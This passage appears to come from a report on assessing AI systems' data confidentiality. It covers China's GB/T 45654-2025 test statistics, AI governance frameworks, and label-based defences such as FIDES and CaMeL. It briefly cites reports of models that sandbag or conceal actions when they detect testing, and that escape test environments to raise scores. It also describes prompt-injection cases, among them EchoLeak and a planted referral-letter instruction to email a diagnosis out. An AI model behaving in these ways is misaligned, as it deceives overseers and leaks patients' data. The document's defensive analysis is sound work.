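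Sensitive data may also attract more attackers, and the estimate of attempts per year should reflect that. This isn't double counting, because it changes how often harm happens rather than how bad it is. But the hospital needs some evidence for the increase, such as its own logs or incidents at similar hospitals, because the label alone doesn't show how many people are trying to get the data.

Nagaraja and Bahsi's method helps prevent double counting in attacks with several steps. They draw a tree for each of three harms: interference with medical procedures, leakage of health records, and loss of access. The branches show the steps that lead to the harm, and the ratings of those steps determine only how feasible the attack is. Severity is counted once, at the top of the tree. If assessors instead added up separate severity scores for a stolen password, an injected instruction and the final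 leak, an attack with more steps would look worse even though it was harder to carry out.

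## China's standards for assessing and grading AI services

The scoring methods above leave an organisation to choose its own tests and limits. For generative AI services in China, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025 sets both, including the number of questions to put to the model. This standard, the *Basic Safety Requirements* from the Standardization Administration of China, has been in force since November 2025. A second standard, still a draft, would give each AI application a risk grade.

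### How GB/T 45654-2025 works

The standard defines a generative AI service as one that provides content to the public, and it mainly targets services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. If the hospital were in China, a leaflet chatbot for patients would meet this definition but its staff assistant would not, although the hospital could still use the standard's tests on it. The standard also lists medical information among the uses that need protection suited to the level of risk, but the provider chooses the protection.

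The main text sets the requirements, and Appendix B, a reference appendix, describes how to check each one and what result to expect. A service complies with a requirement only if it achieves every expected result, apart from a few optional ones. An excellent complaints procedure, for example, can't make up for a failed test of the model's answers.

The appendix gives numbers for the following checks, among others.

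| What assessors check | Smallest sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's records of its checks on data sources | 10% of the records | No data collected or used from a source with over 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each kind, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each kind | At least 98% acceptable |
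| Personal information in the training data | 4,000 items | Consent or another legal ground in every case |
| The model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Many of the other checks concern paperwork. For prompt injection, assessors confirm that the provider has a way to detect malicious input and retains monitoring logs. The appendix doesn't require assessors to try any injections, and it sets no limit on how many may succeed, so a provider could comply with a detector that misses most attacks.

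Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft the standard, so companies under assessment helped choose the pass marks. Their involvement probably makes the marks achievable, but it is also a reason to examine what passing proves.

### Checking the training data

A provider checks each source of training data twice. Before collection, it examines a random sample, and if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy" (*buliang*, 不良), it may not collect from that source. After collection, it samples again, and if the share is above 5 per cent, it may not train on the data.

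The second check catches sources that have changed since the first and sources that passed by luck. The standard doesn't say how large these samples should be. Suppose a provider reads 100 pages from a website where 6 per cent of the pages are bad. It will find five or fewer bad pages, and so accept the site, about 44 per cent of the time. The site would pass two independent checks of this size about 19 per cent of the time.

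The result also depends on what counts as one source, which can be a website, a data supplier or an open dataset. If a supplier offers the contents of 100 websites of equal size, and four of them contain only banned material, then 4 per cent of the package is banned material and the whole package passes. A provider that collected directly from the same sites would have to reject those four.

All the data then go through a filter, which may use keywords, machine-learning classifiers or people. The final manual check allows up to 4 per cent of the items to be unacceptable, so a training set of 100 million documents could pass with 4 million bad ones. The software check has a stricter pass mark of 98 per cent, probably to compensate for bad content that software misses.

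The rules on personal information make no such allowance. A provider needs a person's consent before training on their personal information, and separate consent if the information is sensitive. The appendix also accepts other grounds provided by law. Providers presumably rely on these for news articles and public web pages, because they could not ask everyone named in them for consent.

Assessors sample at least 1,000 items, or 10 per cent, of the data that the provider knows to contain personal information, and check for consent or another legal ground. They also sample at least 4,000 items from the whole training set to find personal information that the provider overlooked. They repeat both checks for sensitive information. Any item without a legal ground results in a fail.

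A sample of 4,000 can easily miss rare violations, so this requirement is less strict than it sounds. If one item in 10,000 contains personal information that the provider has no right to use, the sample will include none of them about 67 per cent of the time. At that rate, a set of 100 million documents would contain 10,000 violations. Ronaghi and colleagues' experiment with patient notes showed that a model can memorise details of individual patients, so the number of violations that remain matters more than the small percentage suggests.

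Conversations with users can also become training data. The provider should record users' permission and give them an easy way to withdraw their input from training, such as an option within four clicks of the main screen. Assessors switch the option off and check that the service's collection status changes to "not collecting". Inspecting later training data would be better evidence that the provider had stopped using the conversations, because this test shows only that the switch works on the screen.

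### The 31 types of risk

The standard sorts the risks in training data and answers into five groups. The first four contain 29 types of risk and make up most of the standard's definition of illegal and unhealthy content. The fifth applies to services with higher requirements, such as medical services.

| Group | Types | Examples | Fewest test questions per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or pornography | 50 |
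| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, breaches of privacy | 20 |
| Failure to meet the needs of particular services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content, content that doesn't help the user | 20 |

Several of these types involve political censorship. The first group covers inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, and undermining national unity and social stability, as well as any other content that Chinese law prohibits. It also includes terrorism and ethnic hatred, which many other countries restrict too. A model could therefore lose marks for praising a massacre or for accurately describing one that the government does not want discussed.

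Censorship also affects what the model learns. If over 5 per cent of a news site's content is of a banned type, a provider can't train on any of the site, including its articles on medicine or football. A model trained on the remaining sources may lack some facts, and changing its instructions would not restore them.

The testing requirements focus most on the first group. Providers must keep a library of at least 10,000 banned or suspicious keywords and update it at least once a week. It must include at least 200 keywords for each type in the first group and at least 100 for each type of discrimination. The other groups have no minimum.

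Only three of the 31 types directly concern confidentiality: disclosing trade secrets, infringing privacy and infringing rights over personal information. With 20 questions each, they could make up as few as 60 of the 2,000 questions in the smallest permitted test bank, or 3 per cent. The tests would show whether a model gives out a celebrity's home address on request. But because they don't involve users with different permissions, they wouldn't show whether a hospital porter can open his neighbour's medical record.

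A hospital outside China that is considering a Chinese model would need the results for each type, because the overall score would be of little use to it. That score could be low because of political answers that nobody at the hospital would mind, or high even though the model protects privacy poorly.

### What a 90 per cent pass mark proves

To test a model's answers, assessors build a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 types of risk and update it at least monthly. They draw at least 1,000 questions at random and have people judge the answers. They also run a test of at least the same size in which software judges the answers. An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 types, and at least 90 per cent of the answers in each test must be acceptable.

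The 90 per cent mark applies to the model's output before other software processes it, so a service that filters its answers may show users fewer bad ones. The questions also concentrate on risky subjects, whereas most people who use a hospital chatbot ask about visiting hours or side effects. The pass mark therefore doesn't mean that one in ten ordinary answers will be unacceptable.

The result is also less precise than it looks. If 900 of 1,000 answers are acceptable, the true rate (the rate over all the questions the assessors might have drawn) could plausibly be anywhere from about 88 to 92 per cent. The table shows how often models with different true rates would pass one test of 1,000 independent questions.

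| True rate of acceptable answers | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 88% | 3% |
| 89% | 17% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 91% | 88% |
| 92% | 99% |

A model slightly below the standard has a fair chance of passing, and one slightly above it can fail. Assessors would need about 916 acceptable answers to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was at least 90 per cent. The second test makes a lucky pass less likely. If people and software judged answers in the same way and used separate samples, a model with a true rate of 89 per cent would pass both tests only about 3 per cent of the time. Much of this safeguard would be lost if a provider could repeat the tests until it passed.

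Averaging across types is a more serious weakness, because a larger sample wouldn't fix it. Suppose the bank has 2,000 questions, with 20 on each of the seven violations of other people's rights, which include endangering their health, defaming them and revealing their private information. A model that answered all 140 of these unacceptably and every other question acceptably would still pass, with a score of about 93 per cent.

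A separate pass mark for each type would prevent this, but the current samples are too small to support one. A random half of the bank would include only about ten questions on privacy, and even if all ten answers were acceptable, the true failure rate could be as high as 26 per cent. Testing each of the 31 types with 300 questions would take 9,300 questions, which is a lot for people to read but practical for software. An easier improvement would be to publish the number of failures for each type, so that a complete failure on one type would at least be visible.

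A model can also score high because its developers improved it using the same questions that appear in the test. The standard suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again, so the final assessment needs questions that weren't in that bank.

### Testing refusals in both directions

A model could do well on the answer test by refusing every difficult question. The standard prevents this with two more banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse, with at least 20 for each type of political or discriminatory content. The other contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health.

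Assessors draw at least 300 questions from each bank. The model has to refuse at least 95 per cent of those from the first bank and no more than 5 per cent of those from the second. These figures come from the reference appendix. The main text says only that a model should refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to draw out illegal or unhealthy content, and should answer all others.

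As a result, a model has to answer ordinary questions about China's political system, and the answer test requires it to do so without producing banned content. The second refusal test checks only whether the model refuses. The standard doesn't define a refusal, so assessors have to decide whether a vague reply that changes the subject counts as one.

Specialised models are an exception. A chatbot for hospital leaflets, for example, doesn't need to answer questions about Chinese history, but those questions then move into the bank of questions it should refuse. This gives the hospital a useful test of whether the chatbot keeps to its subject.

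A measured refusal rate of 95 per cent on only 300 questions is compatible with a true rate of about 92 to 97 per cent. The overall rate can also conceal failure on a single type of question. If a bank of 500 questions has 20 for each of 17 types, a model could answer all 20 about one type, such as the promotion of terrorism, and still refuse 96 per cent overall.

### Filing and enforcement

Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), providers of public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. One stated purpose of GB/T 45654-2025 is to support this filing. Providers can run its tests before filing, and officials and outside assessors can use the same tests to check the results. Providers must repeat their internal assessment after an important update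 to the model.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, had registered more than 700 generative AI models by the end of 2025 and added 48 services in March 2026, according to China Briefing. Intermediaries reportedly charge between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) to help with one filing. These figures show that the filing process is widely used, but not how many applications the regulator rejected or how often it repeated a provider's tests.

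Like the national data-grading standard, GB/T 45654-2025 is recommended rather than compulsory, but China Briefing explains that regulators often use such standards to judge whether a company has obeyed the law. Under those laws, a company that mishandles personal information can be fined up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5 per cent of its turnover in the previous year.

The standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology consider it unclear how enforceable the stricter requirements are, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. A company that updates its model every few weeks would need to test it almost continuously.

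Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's technical centre, said in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of how well models' safeguards work. Under GB/T 45654-2025, providers should already check for backdoors, but assessors verify this mainly by reading technical plans and records. Wang's remarks suggest that a successful filing is better evidence about a model's answers than about its resistance to a skilled attacker.

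### The draft standard for grading applications

GB/T 45654-2025 has only two possible results, compliant or non-compliant. The National Cybersecurity Standardization Technical Committee (TC260), which is responsible for that standard, published a draft standard in July 2026 that would sort AI applications into five risk levels. Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method for Cybersecurity Technology* lists a consultation on the draft from 15 July 2026 to 13 September 2027. China Briefing calls this 14-month period unusually long and takes it as a sign that the committee expects many comments from industry. The details of the draft may therefore change.

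The method has two stages, which follow the Chinese distinction between classification and grading. A developer or operator first identifies the types of risk by looking at three aspects of the application:

- the scenario, meaning the setting and sector, such as healthcare or finance
- the task, such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously
- the capability and autonomy of the AI

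It then grades the risks as low, general, relatively serious, major or extraordinarily major, based on their likelihood and the severity of their effects. The whole application receives the strictest grade that applies. An appendix lists the risks in five areas: computer systems and networks, information, the physical world, people's thinking and wider social effects, and ethics.

Suppose the hospital graded its staff assistant this way. The scenario is healthcare, and the task is supporting decisions, because nurses act on the answers. The only action the assistant can take is searching for documents. If the hospital judged a leaked diagnosis to be a major risk, a wrong dose a relatively serious one and an outage a general one, the application grade would be major.

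Data sensitivity is not one of the three aspects and would affect the grade only through severity. An application that holds no sensitive data, such as a warehouse robot, could therefore still receive a high grade.

Taking the strictest level has the same drawbacks here as for data, and it also gives a company a reason to leave risks off its list. Adding a risk can never improve the grade and may worsen it, so a company that overlooks its most dangerous scenario can get a better grade than a careful competitor. The detailed lists in the draft's appendix should help, because an inspector can ask why a company left out a listed risk.

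The grades have no legal consequences yet. China Briefing suggests that the government could later attach stricter filing, assessment or licensing requirements to the higher levels, and that state-owned companies may require suppliers to conform before the law requires it. It advises companies to design their products and human oversight around a target grade, since changing an application after launch would cost far more. Designing for a grade could make products safer, for example if a company removed an agent's power to make payments, but it could also lead companies to describe their products in whatever way produces the lowest grade. TC260 has also invited organisations to help draft separate security documents for healthcare, finance and broadcasting. The healthcare document may eventually be more useful to a hospital than the general method.

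In June 2026 the state news site Xinhuanet, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and other organisations published a guide to the security of AI assistants, *智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南*. It also has five levels, L1 to L5, but they describe how well an assistant can protect itself, so a higher level means more protection, whereas in the draft standard it means more risk. An L1 product has basic protection, while an L5 product should withstand advanced and persistent attackers. A hospital could use the draft standard to grade the risk of its application, then use the guide to look for a product with enough protection.

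The guide includes methods that GB/T 45654-2025 largely lacks, such as penetration tests and configuration checks. For medical uses, it requires patients' private data to be strictly isolated and doesn't allow an assistant's advice to replace a licensed doctor's. Its editors also recommend building "trusted" knowledge into assistants. Xinhuanet's report on the guide promotes its parent news agency's material for this purpose, which is a reason for buyers to read the recommendation partly as advertising.

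### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The draft standard draws on the AI Safety Governance Framework, a broader document that TC260 has revised every year. The framework lists AI risks and recommends responses, but does not set sample sizes or pass marks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version, from 2024, as more like a "declaration" of goals and principles.

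Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that it showed growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and the loss of human control over AI. According to China Daily, the new version introduced a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. China Briefing points out that the risk areas in the draft grading standard mirror the wider range of risks in this version.

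TC260 released *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026. It keeps the principle on loss of control and the division of risks into three groups: those within the technology, those from its use, and wider effects on society. The main change for an assessor is a stronger emphasis on grading. CCTV News reports that version 3.0 does more than earlier versions to match protective measures to the level of risk.

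Version 3.0 of the framework grades risk by scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use, among other things. The draft standard also uses scenario and intelligence, but its third aspect is the task. The difference matters when applications with the same model and task serve very different numbers of people, such as the hospital's assistant, with 2,000 users, and a national health app that might have 200 million. The framework treats scale as a separate dimension, whereas an assessor using the draft standard would have to account for it when estimating likelihood and severity, and could more easily overlook it. However, the framework's three named dimensions don't distinguish an AI that drafts a prescription from one that sends it to the pharmacy, unless the assessor counts this under scenario or intelligence. An organisation that wants a complete picture should consider scenario, intelligence,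 scale and task.

The framework also has an appendix on grading principles, which takes up three pages of the Chinese text, and one on managing the risks of AI agents, which takes up nine. The main text now treats agents as a separate category and divides their risks into four kinds:

- Identity and permissions: an attacker steals an agent's credentials, or the agent has more authority than it should.
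- Reasoning and planning: the agent misunderstands its task, or someone diverts it to another goal.
- Tools: an attacker takes over a tool or corrupts the results it returns.
- Memory: stored information is wrong, poisoned or stolen.

A separate 90-page TC260 report on agents, summarised in AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, sorts 11 threats by what an agent does (perceiving, planning, remembering and acting). The framework's list is easier to use for an assessment like the hospital's because it has a separate heading for identity and permissions, which is where the porter's attack belongs.

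The separate treatment of agents reflects a change in what AI systems can do. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng explained that an agent's actions in a computer system can now have effects in the physical world. He also said that the framework isn't binding, but that regulators can use it to assess companies. Because it contains no numerical criteria, regulators have considerable discretion in applying it. Companies can therefore expect more predictable results from GB/T 45654-2025 and, eventually, from the grading standard.

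Some of the risks listed in the framework would make assessments less reliable. Version 3.0 cites industry reports of models that recognised they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. It also mentions models that broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. GB/T 45654-2025 has no check for either behaviour.

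## Enforcing sensitivity labels while the system runs

A sensitivity label protects data only if software reads it and acts on it. An organisation can label every document correctly and write sensible rules, yet still run an assistant that applies neither. Assessors therefore have to test whether the running system enforces the labels, rather than rely on the written policy.

### Two failures in Microsoft 365 Copilot

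Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers from a company's emails and documents. Companies can mark an email confidential and set a data loss prevention policy to make Copilot skip it. In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised such emails anyway. *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* (Willing, 2026) reports that the fault came to light on 21 January and affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that inboxes were unaffected and that Microsoft has deployed a fix. But a sent reply often includes the message it answers, so Copilot presumably processed some incoming emails too.

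Microsoft responded that nobody saw information they weren't authorised to see, according to Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026). This is plausible, since people's sent emails and drafts are usually their own. But the label was meant to keep the text away from the AI, whoever was asking. A tester who checked only whether one employee could read another's emails would have found nothing wrong. To find this fault, testers would have needed to put a labelled document in every place Copilot could search, including the drafts folder, and ask about each one from its owner's account.

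The EchoLeak vulnerability of 2025 let an outsider without an account extract data from Copilot by sending a single email, as Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak*. The victim didn't have to click on anything. Researchers at Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 on the CVSS scale and reports no evidence that criminals used it.

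Checking the employee's permissions would not have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot was allowed to use that employee's data and the failure was in where the data went next. Willison (2025), a software developer, attributes the failure to the same combination that Natanzi and Tang warn about: private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. Assessors should look for this combination even if every permission is correct. EchoLeak also got past a classifier that Microsoft had built to detect injected instructions, so having such a filter is weak evidence that a system is protected.

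### Filtering retrieval by permission

A search engine ranks passages by relevance, and the most relevant passage may be one that the user isn't allowed to read. In 98 to 100 per cent of probes in *Securing the Agent* (2026), retrieval without permission checks leaked data between organisations sharing a system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three ways to add these checks.

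| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering during the search | Each passage carries its access rules, and the search returns only what the user may see | A change in the rules can mean updating a very large number of passages |
| Separate stores | Each group of users searches its own store | Documents shared between groups need several copies |
| Filtering after the search | The search returns everything, and software discards forbidden passages before the model receives them | If the filter fails, nothing else protects the passages |

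According to the textbook, filtering after the search is not enough on its own. In its example, an insurance company filters during the search, checks again afterwards and keeps the most restricted documents in a separate store.

Where the filter runs also matters. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated 1,000 queries and found a leakage rate of 0.2 per cent when application code with realistic bugs did the filtering, and no leaks when the database filtered the rows. Two leaks against none is too small a difference to prove much, but there is good reason to filter in the database, because a rule there applies to every program that uses it. A rate of 0.2 per cent would also be far too high for the hospital, since it would mean about 40 leaks a day if each of the 2,000 staff asked ten questions a day.

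The hospital can't base its filter on job titles alone, because a nurse should usually see the records on her own ward but not those on another. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes a gate that checks both the user's role and their relationship to the person the document concerns. The gate is outside the model and doesn't use the wording of the request, so a porter can't get past it by phrasing his request persuasively. The hospital would also need an emergency override for a doctor treating an unconscious patient from another ward. The doctor would record a reason for using it, and somebody would review that reason later.

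A language model would be a poor replacement for this gate. *ARBITER* (2025) used one to enforce role permissions and reached 85 per cent accuracy on invented roles. Its developers accept that this is not yet good enough to deploy. The result fits the earlier evidence that models don't reliably follow access rules.

Permission filters normally check one document at a time, so they can miss what several permitted documents reveal together. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) therefore recommends a second check on the individual people and facts in the retrieved text before the model receives it. This check can help catch a forbidden name in a permitted document, but it can't rule out every inference from the combined text.

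Assessors also need evidence of what the filter did. *AGL-1* (2026) lists the minimum that should be logged for each retrieval: the query, the user's identity, the permission decision and its reason, and the identity and version of each source. With these records, the hospital could check whether the filter had used the current label or an old one.

### Removing text and blocking answers

Redaction removes sensitive text before it reaches the model, so it works best when the task doesn't need that text. For example, an assistant can summarise a discharge letter without the patient's address, but it can't answer a question about her allergies if the software has removed that information.

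*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 118 studies of defences for retrieval systems and found that the defences had serious drawbacks and gave incomplete protection. In one study, removing names and other identifying details made the search find up to 35 per cent fewer relevant documents. It still left leakage rates of 17 per cent on a set of medical conversations and 33 per cent on a set of emails.

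Output blocking checks the answer before the user sees it. Liu and colleagues tested a filter against repeated sequences of eight tokens (words or word fragments). The filter reduced copying of 20-token passages to zero, but an attacker who could ask three questions and adapt them still recovered 48.3 per cent of the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B. A filter for copied text can't stop a model from giving the same fact in different words, or from revealing a fact too short to trigger the filter, such as a one-word diagnosis.

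Filters may also work less well in some languages. One system in the review blocked English attempts to extract data but leaked data in 7.5 per cent of Arabic attempts and 17.5 per cent of Swahili ones. A hospital with multilingual staff should test its filters in the languages they use.

Buyers should also ask what a supplier means by "protection". Only 21 of the 118 studies mainly measured whether protected content reached a user or could be reconstructed. Many of the others measured something else, such as whether an owner could prove afterwards that a system had used their documents.

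A better output check compares the answer with everything the assistant has read. The system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* lists the records an agent has encountered and gives them all to a checker, which looks for exact matches, paraphrases and coded references. The checker is a language model and can make mistakes, but the list gives it specific records to look for.

### How information-flow control works

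Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them through every step, including into text that a model writes. Before an action that could cause harm or send data out, ordinary software checks the labels and allows or blocks the action.

The approach goes back to rules that David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed at MITRE in the 1970s for military computers holding secrets at several levels. "No read up" prevents users from reading anything above their clearance. "No write down" prevents a program working with secrets from writing to a less secret place, so a malicious or manipulated program can't copy a secret file into a public one, even if it was allowed to read the file. EchoLeak broke the second rule, because Copilot was allowed to read the data but should not have sent them outside.

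Bell and LaPadula's rules protect only confidentiality. Kenneth Biba later reversed them to protect integrity, so that unreliable data can't contaminate reliable data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply both ideas to AI agents. In the simplest version, each piece of data has two labels:

- Confidentiality is L (low) for public data or H (high) for secret data.
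- Trustworthiness is T for trusted data or U for untrusted data, which an attacker might have altered.

The labels have an order, L ⊑ H and T ⊑ U, in which *a* ⊑ *b* means that data with label *a* may flow to a place with label *b*. When a model produces text *z* from texts *x* and *y*, the new text takes the more restrictive label of each kind. The symbol ⊔, called the join, stands for this operation:

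label(*z*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*)

| Text in the model's input | Trustworthiness | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Approved leaflet | T | L |
| Staff notes about a patient | T | H |
| Outside web page | U | L |
| Staff notes and web page together | U | H |

The highest-level rule applies separately to each kind of label, so the combined text in the last row is both untrusted and secret, although neither source was both. The rule is cautious because nobody can reliably tell which part of the input influenced which part of the answer.

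Confidentiality labels can also list the people who may read a document. A text made from two documents may then go only to people on both lists. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

Costa and colleagues give two basic rules for refusing an action:

- The trusted-action rule applies to actions with consequences, such as changing a rota. The software refuses the action unless the decision to take it, and every detail supplied with it, has the label T.
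- The permitted-flow rule applies to sending data. If *S* is the set of people allowed to read the data and *R* is the set of recipients, the software refuses unless *R* ⊆ *S*, meaning that every recipient is an allowed reader.

Suppose the hospital's assistant can send emails, and a referral letter in a patient's record contains an instruction to send her diagnosis to a stranger. The permitted-flow rule blocks the email because the stranger isn't an allowed reader. The trusted-action rule also blocks it, because the letter came from outside and makes everything in the model's input untrusted. But if a nurse asked the assistant to read the record and email a summary to the patient's own doctor, the trusted-action rule would block that email too. The permitted-flow rule alone would allow it, but would also let the attacker's letter cause the assistant to send the doctor a false summary.

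Neither rule prevents every leak, because an action can reveal a secret without copying it. If the assistant books an appointment at the HIV clinic only after reading a positive result, anyone who can see the booking can guess the result. Costa and colleagues accept this limitation, because preventing such leaks completely would mean forbidding almost every visible action after the agent has read something secret.

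### What FIDES and CaMeL achieve, and what they cost

Costa and colleagues built these rules into FIDES, a Microsoft research system designed to avoid unnecessary refusals. It stores untrusted text in a variable and gives the main model only the variable's name. The model can then forward an email, for instance, without receiving its contents. If the task requires a summary, a second model with no tools reads the email and stores the summary in another variable. The main model can open a variable when it has to, but its input then becomes untrusted and the rules restrict what it can do next.

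The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks such as summarising emails and making payments, with attacks hidden in the data. When the agents ran on GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with the refusal rules switched off. With the rules on, AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes, but the researchers examined them and concluded that none was a real breach.

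The rules also stopped much legitimate work. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed 50 per cent of tasks, while the ordinary agent completed 42 per cent under the rules and 84 per cent without them. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent under the same rules grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

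The perfect security result depends on perfect labels. The researchers labelled a type of data untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, so no attack could come through data wrongly labelled as trusted. A hospital wouldn't know in advance which types of data its attackers would use.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind also introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. One model turns the user's request into a program before any outside data arrive. A second model reads the data but can't use tools. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL tags data from untrusted sources and checks each tool call against policies that allow or deny it. An instruction hidden in an email can change a summary but can't add a step to the program.

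Reports differ widely on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks while task performance remained comparable. When *SecureClaw* (2026) reran it, none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reran the banking tasks with two models. CaMeL completed 37.5 per cent of them with its policies on, and 67 and 71 per cent with them off.

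Both reruns came from teams with competing systems, so some caution is reasonable. But the difference between policies on and policies off is large enough to matter to any buyer. A supplier could quote the security of one configuration and the usefulness of the other, so the hospital should ask for both figures for the same configuration.

CaMeL's tracking also has gaps. Garby and colleagues found cases where a value kept its public label even though a secret had determined it. A sound design can therefore still leak secrets through an implementation error.

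### Successors from 2026

Several of FIDES's developers argue that the usual comparison is unfair because ordinary agents often need a person to approve each important action. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measured how many AgentDojo tasks agents could finish safely without any approvals. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent finished 24.3 per cent, FIDES 50.1 per cent and Prudentia, the paper's new agent, 59.1 per cent.

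Prudentia gives the model the applicable rules so that it can plan around them. It can also prompt the user to endorse a document, which changes its label to trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. This reduces the risk that people tire of the requests and approve them without reading them. However, a careless endorsement removes the protection against every instruction in the email.

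Garby and colleagues used machine-checked proofs to rule out the kind of tracking gaps they had found in CaMeL. Their agent completed 75 per cent of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 and its rules on. Across three models, only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced those instructions. Labels can't prevent this, because the user had asked the agent to trust the file. For the same reason, they wouldn't reveal a false dose in a leaflet that the hospital had labelled as trusted.

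*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) showed that a group of agents that pass work to each other can be insecure even if CaMeL protects each one. An agent may include untrusted text in its request to another agent, which then treats the whole request as a trusted instruction. The paper's solution sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the labels attached. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent and zero with the separate channels.

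These attacks were not very demanding for the newest models. None succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, although persistent attackers often defeated the same model in the earlier browser tests, so the experiment is better evidence about a specific weakness than about how often real attacks would succeed. It also suggests that CaMeL's restrictions hinder stronger models less. On industrial tasks, CaMeL reduced completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models. The refusal policies were off in all these tests, so CaMeL could reduce completion further in a working system.

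Other new designs preserve labels over time. *Flowsh* (2026) keeps them on files after an agent's session ends. *SPA* (2026) carries them from one query to the next and also checks what appears on the user's screen. If labels did not persist, a hospital assistant could save a secret diagnosis in its conversation memory and later treat it as unlabelled text.

### When restrictive labels spread too far

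The rule for combining labels never loosens restrictions. If a random half of the hospital's 2,000 staff could read each document, only about two people could read a summary of ten documents (2,000 × 0.5¹⁰). Real permissions overlap more, but the number of permitted readers still tends to shrink. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that every piece of data can eventually carry every label, which defeats the purpose of labels. Coarse labels, such as Flowsh's single label for a whole file, make this worse.

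In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this spread, known as label creep, in groups of agents. Each agent permanently took the highest label of anything it received. Labels spread less when agents could communicate directly, because fewer intermediaries handled the sensitive data. Using more agents and giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them also helped.

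However, direct communication takes a lot of work to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, 5 agents have 10 connections and 20 agents have 190. None of the designs eliminated the problem, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to lower labels. Their simulation used random tasks and no actual language models, so its findings about which designs help are more reliable than its estimates of how much they help.

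One proposed remedy is to ignore inputs that had little effect on the answer when choosing its label. *GIF* (2026) estimates an input's influence by slightly changing its numerical representation and measuring how much the output changes. If a patient record had almost no influence, the answer might not need the record's label. This could prevent many unnecessary restrictions, but if the method underestimated a secret input's influence, the system would release secret data with a public label.

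FIDES's design also allows looser labelling of very short answers. If the second model can return only "yes" or "no", an attacker has little room to insert an instruction, which is a good reason to relax the trustworthiness label. Short answers often don't justify relaxing the confidentiality label, because a single word can still reveal sensitive information, such as whether a patient has HIV.

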